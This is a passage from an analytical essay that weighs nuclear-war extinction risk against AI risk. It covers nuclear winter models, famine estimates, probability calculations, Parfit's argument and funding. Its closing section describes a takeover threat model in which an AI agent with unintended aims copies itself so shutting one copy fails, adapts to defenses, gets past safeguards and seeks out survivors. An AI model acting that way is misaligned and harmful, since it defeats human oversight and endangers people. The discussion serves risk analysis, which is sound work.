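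*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated a war in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot reached the Southern Hemisphere within two weeks. After a year, the world was 9.5°C colder on average, compared with about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age. Sunlight at the surface stayed below 40% of normal for three years and took about ten years to recover. Global rainfall fell by about 58%, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. A 2007 simulation of the same war with an older climate model gave similar results.

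The simulated nuclear winter would still be much milder than the darkness that followed the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, when most species died out. The asteroid's fires put tens of billions of tonnes of soot into the air, at least a hundred times as much as in the simulated nuclear war. Sunlight fell well below 1% of normal, the level at which photosynthesis in the ocean largely stops. In the simulated nuclear winter, some polar regions got less than 5% of their normal light in the first summer, but most of the world got far more.

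### Would the soot get that high?

Coupe and colleagues started their simulation with the soot already in the upper atmosphere, rather than simulating burning cities. They used an earlier estimate by Toon and others of how much soot the fires would produce. Toon and Alan Robock of Rutgers University, both among Coupe's co-authors, have written or co-written most of the modern research on nuclear winter. The main challenge to that research comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists built the first atomic bombs.

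In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires as well as the climate. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* uses a scenario Robock and Toon had used, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. When the Los Alamos group placed 5 million tonnes of soot at an altitude of 9 to 13 km, their model produced about as much cooling as the earlier ones. But in their simulation of the fires, the cities produced only 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed low enough for rain to remove. None of their runs based on the simulated fires led to a nuclear winter. According to 80,000 Hours, Robock and Toon's models show global cooling of 1–2°C in this scenario, while the Los Alamos model shows no more than half a degree, mostly near the poles.

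The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere, but disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a working paper from Nagasaki University, also traces their opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run, and that it left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into cloud. Reisner's group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) with new simulations that used a range of fuel loads. They said that their winds were gentle enough for a firestorm and that a short run captured the soot that mattered. They accepted that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that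 one was unlikely anyway in the dense, mostly concrete cities of India and Pakistan. They agreed that the heat from condensing water needed more research.

Later research contradicted that last point. Researchers who compared dry and moist plumes found that moisture carries a firestorm's smoke much higher, and that a relative humidity of about 50% is enough to get it into the stratosphere. They warned against using dry simulations for this purpose and named the 2018 study as an example. But their result applies only if a firestorm forms, so it does not address the argument about concrete. The Los Alamos group did get a firestorm in their simulation with the most fuel and still did not find that it sent much soot into the stratosphere, though that simulation has the same weakness if its plume was dry.

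It may therefore be a mistake to split the difference between the two groups. In a discussion of *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a reader argued that a burning city either becomes a firestorm and sends up a lot of soot, or doesn't and sends up little. An average of the two describes neither case. The reader thought about 100 firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter, so the risk depends on how many cities would become firestorms.

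Both sides have a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours found nine published papers that estimate how much a nuclear war would cool the world, and Robock or Toon worked on six of them. Both men also believe that fear of nuclear winter helps keep the peace. Los Alamos belongs to the US Department of Energy, which has reasons to prefer that its weapons not endanger the US itself. These interests don't show who is right, but they make the small number of independent studies a bigger problem.

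*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, contains no new modeling and does not take a side. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests, especially about fires and how people would respond. Nobody has good data on how much flammable material a modern city contains. The committee also thought that a state would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and the committee's largest war scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Coupe's. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), written about the review for the Arms Control Association, described scientists as divided.

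In the Exeter study, the newest, a simulated war on the Ukraine-Russia border cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year and Russia by about 5°C, with effects lasting around six years. This is further evidence that soot from even a regional war could disrupt the climate if it rises high enough. There is still more doubt about the fires than about the soot's effect on the climate.

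### From soot to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers and nine colleagues, including Robock and Toon, estimated what different amounts of soot would do to the food supply. They fed the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries, then compared the remaining food with what people need. Two of their six scenarios show the range:

| | 47 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot |
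| --- | --- | --- |
| War | India and Pakistan | United States and allies against Russia |
| Warheads (100 kilotons each) | 500 | 4,400 |
| Fall in calories from major crops | Up to 50% | About 90% |
| Direct deaths from the explosions | 164 million | 360 million |
| People without food by the end of year two | 2.5 billion | 5.3 billion |

The estimates assume that all international trade in food stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. They also assume that countries give people half of the grain now fed to livestock, and ration food so that as many people as possible survive. Trade and sharing would make the results much less severe. If people around the world shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now grown for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With 150 million tonnes, the same measures would provide only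 about 1,080 of the roughly 1,900 calories each person needs a day.

Xia's group left out most of the ways farmers might adapt, such as switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses or producing food that needs little sunlight. They also left out several things that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, contaminated land and ruined infrastructure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, an October 2026 paper, warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions. Damage to the ozone layer would add to the death toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer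 than the deaths from famine.

Xia uses population figures from 2010, when the countries studied had 6.7 billion people. In the largest scenario, about a billion of them survive the blasts and famine, many in places where crops would still grow. Wheat provides nearly half of Australia's calories once trade stops, and it does well there in the models because the cooler weather suits it. With 150 million tonnes of soot, Australia's modelled output of major crops and fish in the second year was 24% above normal. New Zealand also did better than most countries, and 80,000 Hours cites a separate study that found the country's farms would probably still produce more than its people need.

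The crop model behind these results covered spring wheat and ignored killing frosts, and Australian farms depend on fuel and machinery that might stop arriving. Xia's group also expected refugees from hungrier countries. But humanity would go extinct only if Australia, New Zealand and every other refuge failed completely. Ladish mentions two others: equatorial regions, where the cooling is closer to 5°C and some farming could continue, and groups that seize enough stored food to last until they find new sources.

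### Oman's estimate

Luke Oman, a climate modeler on the pessimistic side, gave the most informative estimate of the risk of extinction. He wrote the 2007 study of the 150-million-tonne scenario with Robock and Georgiy Stenchikov. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, later asked him how likely that scenario was to kill everyone. Oman put the probability "in the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000". He could not think of anyone who would give a higher estimate, and two colleagues he asked gave answers like "very close to 0".

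Oman's estimate is one person's judgment about a question that goes well beyond climate science. Ladish found it plausible but warned that it could not replace a thorough analysis. Still, Oman had no obvious reason to play down his own results, and his estimate is much lower than Ladish's upper limit of 1%, even though Oman was asked to assume the worst about the soot.

If there were a 10% chance of a war that severe this century, Oman's range would imply a chance of extinction from it between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, at least a hundred times higher. Part of the gap could be because Ord also counts existential catastrophes short of extinction. 80,000 Hours counts them too, and estimates the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

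### Six in a trillion

In 2024 Vasco Grilo tried to calculate the risk from its parts. For an average year between 2025 and 2050, he multiplied three probabilities:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The 1.31% is the chance that somebody explodes a nuclear weapon as an act of war that year. Grilo took it from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users gave a 29% chance of this happening before 2050. The yearly figure is close to the historical rate, since such attacks occurred in only one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023.

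The 4.22% is the chance that, once this happens, the war leaves the world with too little food. Grilo simulated a million wars, varying the number of explosions, the share aimed at cities and the soot from each kiloton. He fitted the distribution for soot per kiloton to two published estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 70. He counted food as insufficient above 84 million tonnes of soot. By his reading of Xia's results, not everyone could survive beyond that point, even if people shared food fairly and wasted none.

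The last factor, one in a million, is the chance that a food shortage of this kind kills everyone. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a roughly one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any given year.

He then combined the product with a second estimate, which he had derived from the death tolls of past wars. It put the yearly chance of a war causing extinction at 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The geometric mean of the two is:

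√(5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻¹²

This is about 6 in a trillion per year.

We can run the calculation backward to see what Ord's estimate would require. One in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 per year. Leaving past wars aside and keeping Grilo's first two factors, the last one would have to be:

0.00001 ÷ (0.0131 × 0.0422) ≈ 1.8%

About one in 55 of these global famines would have to end in extinction or another existential catastrophe, a rate 18,000 times Grilo's figure and 180 times the top of Oman's range. Using Oman's highest figure as the last factor instead gives a risk of about 1 in 180,000 per century.

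In this calculation, the dispute over soot also matters little for extinction. If every nuclear attack, however small, caused a global food shortage, the second factor would rise from 4.22% to 100%, which would increase the product only 24-fold. Whether Robock or Reisner is right could determine whether billions of people survive, but the extinction estimate depends much more on what happens to the last survivors, which no climate model covers.

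### Can anyone know a risk that small?

The last factor is also the weakest. One reader of Grilo's article objected that he had used the typical lifespan of a mammal species, a million years, when he needed the chance that a species would survive a severe food shortage. The reader added that if humans already face a one-in-a-million risk as mammals, and face the same risk after a nuclear war, then the war adds no risk. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a disaster like this would bring them down to the level of a typical species. That avoids the contradiction but gives no reason to think the two levels match. A species' lifespan also gives a risk per year, while a nuclear winter would last about a decade, so even by Grilo's reasoning the figure should probably be closer to one in 100,000.

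Averaging in an estimate based on past wars is also open to question. It cut the result by a factor of 93, but none of those wars involved weapons that could change the world's climate. An ordinary average of the two estimates would have been nearly 50 times higher than the geometric mean that was used.

Even if Grilo had chosen every number well, the model itself could be wrong, and when a model gives a minuscule probability, most of the real risk may come from that possibility. Another reader calculated that a 10% chance that the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000 makes the overall risk at least 1 in a million, even if the risk is otherwise practically zero. The same reader pointed out that a standard financial model in 2007 would have given astronomically low odds of the mortgage defaults that soon followed.

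Grilo replied that something can be hard to model without being likely. Human bodies are complicated, he said, but nobody will grow to be ten meters tall. He added that for the superforecasters to be right about nuclear extinction, his model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk. His critic didn't find that surprising for a model with such a low estimate, and noted that we have measured billions of people but never observed a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

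The critic has the stronger argument, because it is hard to see how anyone could be confident enough about an unprecedented war, followed by an unprecedented famine, to justify odds of 6 in a trillion. But the objection doesn't support Ord's estimate either. If the critic's example is read as a yearly risk, the minimum of 1 in a million a year comes to about 1 in 10,000 per century, which matches 80,000 Hours' figure and is a tenth of Ord's.

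The objection matters more for the comparison with AI. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times his nuclear figure. He started with the same one-in-a-million rate for mammals and raised it tenfold on his own judgment. He did not multiply it by the chances of several earlier steps, as he had with nuclear war, or average it with the historical record, in which machines have never caused human extinction. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from this difference in method. If the nuclear risk were raised to 1 in a million a year to allow for errors in the model, his AI figure would be only ten times as high.

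### Larger arsenals and dirtier bombs

Grilo's calculation stops in 2050 and assumes arsenals of about today's size, while Ord's estimate covers a century. Shulman agrees with Grilo that Ord's figure is too high and that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly. But he points out that a renewed arms race could produce far larger arsenals, or warheads built to leave lasting radiation, and estimates based on current weapons would not apply to those.

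The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, far more than it has today. 80,000 Hours calculated that if China built weapons as fast as the Soviet Union did between 1950 and 1985, and the United States and Russia kept pace, the total could pass 100,000 by 2050. At 100 kilotons each, they could flatten about 3.3 million km², nearly the area of all the world's urban land. 80,000 Hours considers such a build-up unlikely, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected only about 13,500 warheads in 2040. But the tensions that lead states to build more weapons also make war more likely, so a nuclear war later this century could well follow an arms race.

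More warheads would not necessarily make a nuclear winter proportionally worse. The cities with the most fuel can burn only once, and the National Academies committee noted that the loss of sunlight may level off when the smoke is thick enough. But extra warheads could be used against countries that current war plans do not target, including southern countries where food would otherwise keep growing.

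Ordinary fallout fades within weeks, so people can wait it out in a shelter. A *salted bomb* contains material that the explosion turns into longer-lived isotopes, which could make land uninhabitable for months or years. Ladish doubts that anyone will build enough of them to matter, because they would spread longer-lasting fallout but no more of it than ordinary warheads. Covering the whole Earth would cost about as much as the largest existing arsenals and serve no military purpose. Russia has claimed to have a 100-megaton underwater weapon that might work this way, but he does not expect it to deploy many. His estimate of under 1% applies only to existing arsenals, and he warned that extinction could become more likely if states deployed many more warheads or changed their designs.

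## Does a nuclear war matter less if humanity survives it?

A nuclear war that killed five billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the other three billion eventually rebuilt. Whether nuclear war should therefore rank below AI depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose most people, which we can't learn from climate models or forecasts. Many people who rank AI first accept the answer that the philosopher Derek Parfit gave at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

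### Parfit's comparison

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two steps makes the bigger difference. He believed the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger, though he thought most people would choose the step from peace to the 99% war. The first step is bigger if measured by deaths alone. With eight billion people alive, it adds 7.92 billion deaths, and the second adds 80 million.

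Parfit's reason was that humanity's future could be very long. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who ever lives, and killing them too would prevent all those later lives. He thought this should persuade utilitarians, who would count all the happiness lost, and also people who care most about science, the arts and moral progress, since humanity's greatest achievements may still lie ahead.

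80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* makes the same comparison, and specifies that civilization recovers after the war that kills 99% of people. It then gives a rough estimate that one generation per century for 100 million years would mean a million future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be as bad as the certain loss of one generation, which is why people who accept the argument care so much about small differences in extinction risk.

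This view depends on several claims about future people. The easiest to accept is that harm to them counts. In 80,000 Hours' example, a child cuts their foot on broken glass you left in a forest, and this seems no less bad if it happens a hundred years from now. But extinction would leave no future people to be hurt, so a utilitarian reader must also accept that it is a loss when people who would have been happy never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this in the 1970s, arguing that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

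The argument also assumes that the future would be good on balance, and long. Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would last about six more centuries on average, far short of a million generations. Parfit's conclusion is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is unusually high now and will later fall.

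### Counting only the living

The main alternative is to rank risks by how many people alive today they are expected to kill. On this view, a war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people, and the chance of a war matters far more than the chance that it kills everyone.

80,000 Hours estimates in its profile of nuclear war that there is about a one in ten chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That gives the average person roughly a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, similar to the chance of being murdered, and comes to about 80 million expected deaths. Extinction adds very little to this total. Even if all of the 1-in-10,000 existential risk that 80,000 Hours estimates were extinction risk, it would account for 800,000 of those deaths.

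On Parfit's view, those 80 million deaths are just as bad, but the loss of the future counts too. With a million generations at stake, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss outweighs all the other deaths. Nuclear war therefore matters more on his view than on the alternative, and it falls in the ranking only because the importance of AI rises even more.

The 2022 tournament's medians show how much can depend on this choice. Suppose that catastrophes short of extinction kill an average share *x* of humanity, and that *x* is the same for both risks. The superforecasters' figures then give these expected shares of humanity killed by 2100:

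- AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × *x*
- Nuclear weapons: 0.074% + 3.93% × *x*

The two are equal when *x* is about 14%. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by definition, so the true average could easily be higher than 14%. Nuclear weapons would then rank first, even though AI ranks higher on extinction. The calculation is crude, because it combines medians and because AI catastrophes might be deadlier than nuclear ones, but it shows that someone with these forecasts could rank either risk first, depending on how much weight they give the future.

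People with higher estimates for AI don't face that choice, because with the specialists' figures, AI comes first whatever *x* is. 80,000 Hours points out that cutting the chance of something that would kill everyone by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives in expectation, not counting anyone yet to be born. Neel Nanda, whom it advised and who now leads a research team at Google DeepMind, was skeptical of *longtermism*, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. He went into AI safety anyway because he thought AI endangered people alive today.

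### Would the survivors last?

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war have a future. Luisa Rodriguez, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that almost all of the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems stop working for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes:

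| Share killed at first | Survivors at first | Other damage | People she expects to survive the collapse | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Several tens of millions | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
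| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, worse cooling and biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands after some decades | "Fairly unlikely" |

The worst famine that Lili Xia's group modelled, with about a billion survivors, is closest to the second case. Parfit's 99% war would leave 80 million people, a hundred times as many as in the third case. Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than survival only when the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

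Her first reason for optimism is that shops and warehouses hold enough food and other goods to keep a smaller population alive for between a year and a decade. She calls this the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, and expects people to use it to learn how to farm, fish and hunt. A nuclear winter would last about a decade at most, and ordinary farming would become much easier after that.

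Those skills can be harder to learn than they seem. Rodriguez describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well, such as the more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition, who died in the Arctic without the Inuit's hunting techniques. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves. She calculates that even if only a tenth of them kept their land and tools, more than 50 million people could probably live without modern systems after the first catastrophe.

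She also expects the survivors to be scattered, so that a drought or an epidemic that wipes out one group spares the others. To show how much this helps, she imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

If each group of survivors had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% with eight groups of a million, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups so large would each face a 99% chance. She puts the minimum number of people humanity needs to start again at 100 to 1,000, and notes that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

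The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 1% chance of a shock that killed every group, the risk of extinction could not fall below 1%, no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez says that her calculation understates the risk to the extent that the groups' fates are linked, and a nuclear winter would link them for its first decade. She argues that even then, conditions would vary a lot between regions. She calls her work a first step and reports that only five to ten hours went into the question of whether the mildest catastrophe would cause a collapse at all. Her qualitative conclusion looks sound for any war with today's arsenals, since it would take several further disasters to reduce a billion people to a few thousand.

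### Survival without recovery

Rodriguez left aside the possibility that people survive but never rebuild. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, takes its case against optimism about rebuilding from Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Belfield argues that many people are too optimistic because they imagine history as a series of stages and expect that, after a collapse, progress would simply start again from an earlier one. Earlier societies fell only a short way, Belfield says, because most of their people were farmers who could go on farming. Belfield compares modern civilization to somebody high up a "rungless ladder", with nothing to hold on to during a fall and no way to climb back.

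Fuel is the most concrete obstacle to rebuilding an industrial economy after a nuclear war. The first industrial nations started with coal that miners could reach with simple tools, but industrial societies have since used up much of the easily reached coal and oil. Extracting what remains often requires deep mines, offshore rigs and other products of an industrial economy. Survivors might also lose the knowledge to run such an economy, since few people understand more than a small part of one. A world permanently stuck at a preindustrial level would be an existential catastrophe even with hundreds of millions of people in it. It would also be unable to deflect an asteroid or protect itself against other natural threats that an industrial society might manage.

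Jeffrey Ladish is more hopeful and expects survivors to keep the basic technologies and regain the rest fairly quickly. 80,000 Hours thinks a refuge in the Southern Hemisphere would keep much of today's technology. That is the best reply to the argument about fuel, which assumes that industry stops everywhere. Australia, which has some of the best prospects for food in Xia's models, is also one of the world's largest coal exporters. New Zealand is worse placed because it imports all its refined fuel and its farms would produce much less without diesel. Permanent stagnation seems unlikely if even one industrial country survives, but nobody has studied this as closely as the cooling or the famine.

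### Who would rule afterward?

Ladish argued that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. A reader replied that this answered only part of the question, because all of his evidence was consistent with nuclear war being a major existential risk if it changed the course of civilization for the worse or left it more vulnerable to later dangers. The reader thought that most kinds of collapse would probably not do lasting damage, but was much less sure of this than of people surviving the war itself.

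Ord has a term for this kind of danger. A *risk factor* makes an existential catastrophe likelier without being one itself, much as smoking makes a fatal illness likelier. Its contribution is the amount of existential risk that would disappear without it:

contribution = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe with the factor at its minimum)

Ord's main example in *The Precipice* is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if we knew the great powers would not fight. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7%, or about 17 times the 0.1% he gave for nuclear war.

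Ord's 1.7% is a rough guess, and not all of it comes from nuclear war, because great powers could fight without nuclear weapons and the fear of war can do harm even if no war happens. It also overlaps with his estimate for AI, which accounts for well over half of his total, so much of the 1.7% presumably consists of AI catastrophes that war or rivalry made more likely. If so, preventing a great-power war would also reduce the risk from AI.

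Carl Shulman thinks nuclear war is very unlikely to cause human extinction but could still do permanent harm. He believes that asking whether current arsenals could cause extinction "misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons". In his example, a war destroys Russia and most of the NATO economies, along with the supply chains that make their computer chips, and China comes to dominate the world just as somebody is building extremely powerful AI. Shulman thinks this would make *lock-in* considerably more likely. Lock-in is a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse, in this case a dictatorship in which one ruler's values override everybody else's. This could happen without a severe nuclear winter. He also worries that an all-out war could release secret stocks of biological weapons while wrecking the defenses against them.

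Belfield makes a more general version of the argument about values. He warns that restarting civilization would be like rerolling a hundred-sided die after getting a good number. If today's world is unusually peaceful and liberal by historical standards, a civilization that started again would probably turn out worse, and the chaos after a collapse might favor militarized dictatorships.

Vasco Grilo, who put the yearly risk of nuclear extinction at 6 in a trillion, is unconvinced. He sees a pattern in which people overestimate a risk, closer analysis lowers the estimate, and discussion moves to "more poorly understood aspects of the risk", such as what a war would do to humanity's values. He also thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best projects for preventing nuclear deaths were also the best for preventing a permanent dictatorship. He argues that people worried about dictatorship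 should work on that directly. He told Shulman that he would not be surprised if the chance of AI lock-in due to nuclear war this century were below 1 in 100 million.

The warning about shifting arguments is reasonable, but it does not fit Shulman very well, since he never relied on a high risk of extinction in the first place. The 1 in 100 million is also hard to defend. The Metaculus forecasts that Grilo used imply about a 3% chance of a war with more than 1,000 nuclear explosions before 2050. For the risk of lock-in to be as low as he suggests, such a war would have to have less than a 1-in-3-million chance of leading to it:

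0.00000001 ÷ 0.032 ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

It is difficult to see how anybody could be that confident about politics after the largest war in history.

80,000 Hours raises a better objection in its profile of nuclear war, which is that nobody knows whether the indirect effects would be good or bad overall. Survivors might govern dangerous technologies more carefully, and slower progress might give them more time to do it. 80,000 Hours guesses that the indirect effects are no more likely than the direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe, which would keep the total near 1 in 10,000. That may be too low if powerful AI arrives within a few decades, because whoever emerged from the war most powerful could then use AI to make their rule permanent. But this argument for nuclear war's importance depends on AI soon being powerful enough to determine the future, which is also the main premise for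 ranking AI first.

### From a ranking to a budget

Even if AI is the greater threat, the next dollar might do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to it) and solvability, often called tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). Because these three factors are multiplied together, a smaller problem can still be the better choice if almost nobody is working on it or if it is much easier to solve.

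80,000 Hours currently ranks loss of control of advanced AI first, nearly tied with AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Conflict between great powers is in the next group, along with global health, factory farming and climate change. In its profile of nuclear war, 80,000 Hours recommends working on the problem but calls it less pressing than the top problems. It considers nuclear war "one of the most pressing problems facing the world today" even leaving existential risk aside.

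Grilo reached a far more lopsided result. He estimated that the world spent about $4 billion on reducing nuclear risk in 2020 and $114 million on AI safety research in 2023, a ratio of about 35. He multiplied this by his ratio between the two extinction risks:

1.69 million × 35.4 ≈ 59.8 million

By this measure, AI poses about 60 million times as much extinction risk as nuclear weapons for each dollar already spent on the problem. Grilo did not believe AI grants were really 60 million times as effective, because nuclear work also has indirect benefits, but he concluded that anyone trying to prevent extinction should focus on AI.

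Neither factor is reliable. Allowing for possible errors in Grilo's nuclear model reduces the first from 1.69 million to about ten. The second rests on a range of $1–10 billion from 80,000 Hours, which one reader called a wild guess. 80,000 Hours now puts nuclear spending at about $1 billion a year, after discounting money that does little to reduce the risk. Its guide to the world's problems gives about the same figure for AI alignment and control, so the second factor falls to about one and AI's advantage is about tenfold.

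Most of the nuclear money also comes from governments, which seldom pay outsiders to challenge their policies. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has a budget of around $25 billion, but nearly $20 billion goes to modernizing weapons. 80,000 Hours' profile puts philanthropic spending at about $30 million a year for nuclear security and at least $50 million for preventing an AI catastrophe, so a private donor could reasonably consider nuclear war more neglected.

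Shulman would mostly judge nuclear projects by the lives they save now, as the charity evaluator GiveWell judges malaria programs. He has favored giving nuclear projects unconnected with AI less than 1% of what he would give to AI, because he thinks AI risks are larger, nearer and easier to reduce with extra money. But he also thinks an exceptionally good way of preventing nuclear war would beat GiveWell's charities on present lives alone, and would also benefit future generations.

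The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research estimated that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals is about 5,250 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities at preventing death and ill health. It warned that further research would almost certainly lower the figure. Grilo cut it by 99%, which still leaves lobbying about 50 times as cost-effective. So even someone who thinks nuclear war has practically no chance of causing human extinction can consider nuclear work one of the best ways to save lives.

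### Who pays for nuclear security

Private funding for nuclear work has fallen. The MacArthur Foundation, then the field's largest private funder, announced in early 2021 that it would leave, and its last grants ran out in 2023. Ruhl calculates that it had given about $15 million a year, roughly a third of the field's $47 million. Another likely source disappeared in late 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's foundation had made one of its largest grants partly to support nuclear work.

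MacArthur's departure looks like a judgment about the foundation's own program rather than a response to the ranking of AI above nuclear war. The foundation had made a "big bet" on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and an outside evaluation found no clear path from that strategy to its goals.

People who take the long-term view have also put money into nuclear security. Grilo counted $15.3 million in nuclear-risk reduction grants influenced by funders aligned with effective altruism, including nearly $6 million for Alan Robock and Brian Toon's research on nuclear winter. He thought almost all of it would have done more good in AI safety. Ruhl advises donors to keep funding nuclear work but to concentrate on the largest wars, because a war ten times as big could do far more than ten times the damage. He wants donors to spend more on stopping a war from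 escalating after the first nuclear weapon explodes, a subject that governments and foundations have mostly avoided.

Some of that money has begun to arrive. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced awards to 20 organizations and described Carnegie as the field's largest philanthropic funder. Eight of the awards came through a new consortium that Carnegie runs with other donors, including Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which both have close ties to effective altruism. One of the largest grants, $650,000, went to the think tank New America to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The consortium had $5.44 million to give, enough to fund 12 of the nearly 500 applications it received.

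## What difference does it make that a warhead has no aims of its own?

The survivors of a nuclear war would face cold, hunger and perhaps violence from one another, but the weapons that caused the disaster would already have exploded. An AI system that caused a disaster in pursuit of some aim might still be pursuing it afterward, and the survivors might be an obstacle to it. Many people who rank AI first think this is the biggest difference between the two threats.

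The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a well-known version of the argument in *Nexus* (2024). He wrote that atom bombs do not decide whom to kill and cannot improve themselves or invent more powerful bombs. An autonomous drone can choose a target, and an AI system can design a new weapon or a better AI system. Harari concluded that AI is an agent rather than a tool.

AI would be a new kind of danger if it pursued something its makers never intended, or did what they asked by means they would have forbidden. The ability to choose targets is a weaker distinction between AI and a warhead. A land mine kills people whom nobody picked out, yet we don't call it an agent, and a drone that selects among the vehicles its operators told it to destroy is not very different.

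Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI since the early 2000s, posted a list on Twitter in 2023 of ten reasons why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Some are about predictability, such as the fact that scientists understand how a bomb works and can calculate its power before setting it off. Others are about how well governments can control the technology. The ones that bear on aims and copying come first: nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not replicate themselves. (He adds that they do not improve themselves either.)

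A system that is smarter than people is dangerous in this way only if it is trying to do something. Chess programs have been better than every human player for years without threatening anyone. Intelligence makes an aim easier to achieve, so Yudkowsky's first point depends on AI having aims that conflict with ours.

Copying makes an AI agent hard to stop. Every warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large, conspicuous factories to produce. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run many copies. Shutting down one copy achieves little if the others are still running. The copies also share flaws, so if one has the wrong aim, the others probably do too. Hardware still limits the number of copies, because the largest models need racks of specialized chips and a lot of electricity.

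Things without aims can copy themselves too. In 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread to thousands of computers within a day or so. It could use only the security holes that Morris had built it to use, so administrators stopped it by closing them, whereas an AI agent could look for others.

### What an agent could do that a bomb cannot

An agent, in the sense that matters here, picks actions for their expected results and tries something else when they fail. It needs neither consciousness nor hatred. The argument credits such a system with four abilities that a warhead lacks, and they affect different parts of the risk:

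| Ability | Chance of a disaster | Chance that a disaster leaves no one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the harm without a human decision | Higher | Little changed |
| Adapting to defenses | Higher | Higher |
| Seeking out survivors | Little changed | Higher |
| Continuing after the first blow | Little changed | Higher |

Nuclear weapons have never exploded in war without someone ordering it. An AI system that could start a disaster by itself would add another possible cause, since people could still start one too. That makes a disaster more likely but doesn't determine how many people would survive it. The ability to adapt to defenses affects both the chance of a disaster and the number of survivors, because an agent that can get past a safeguard could later use the same ability to get into a shelter.

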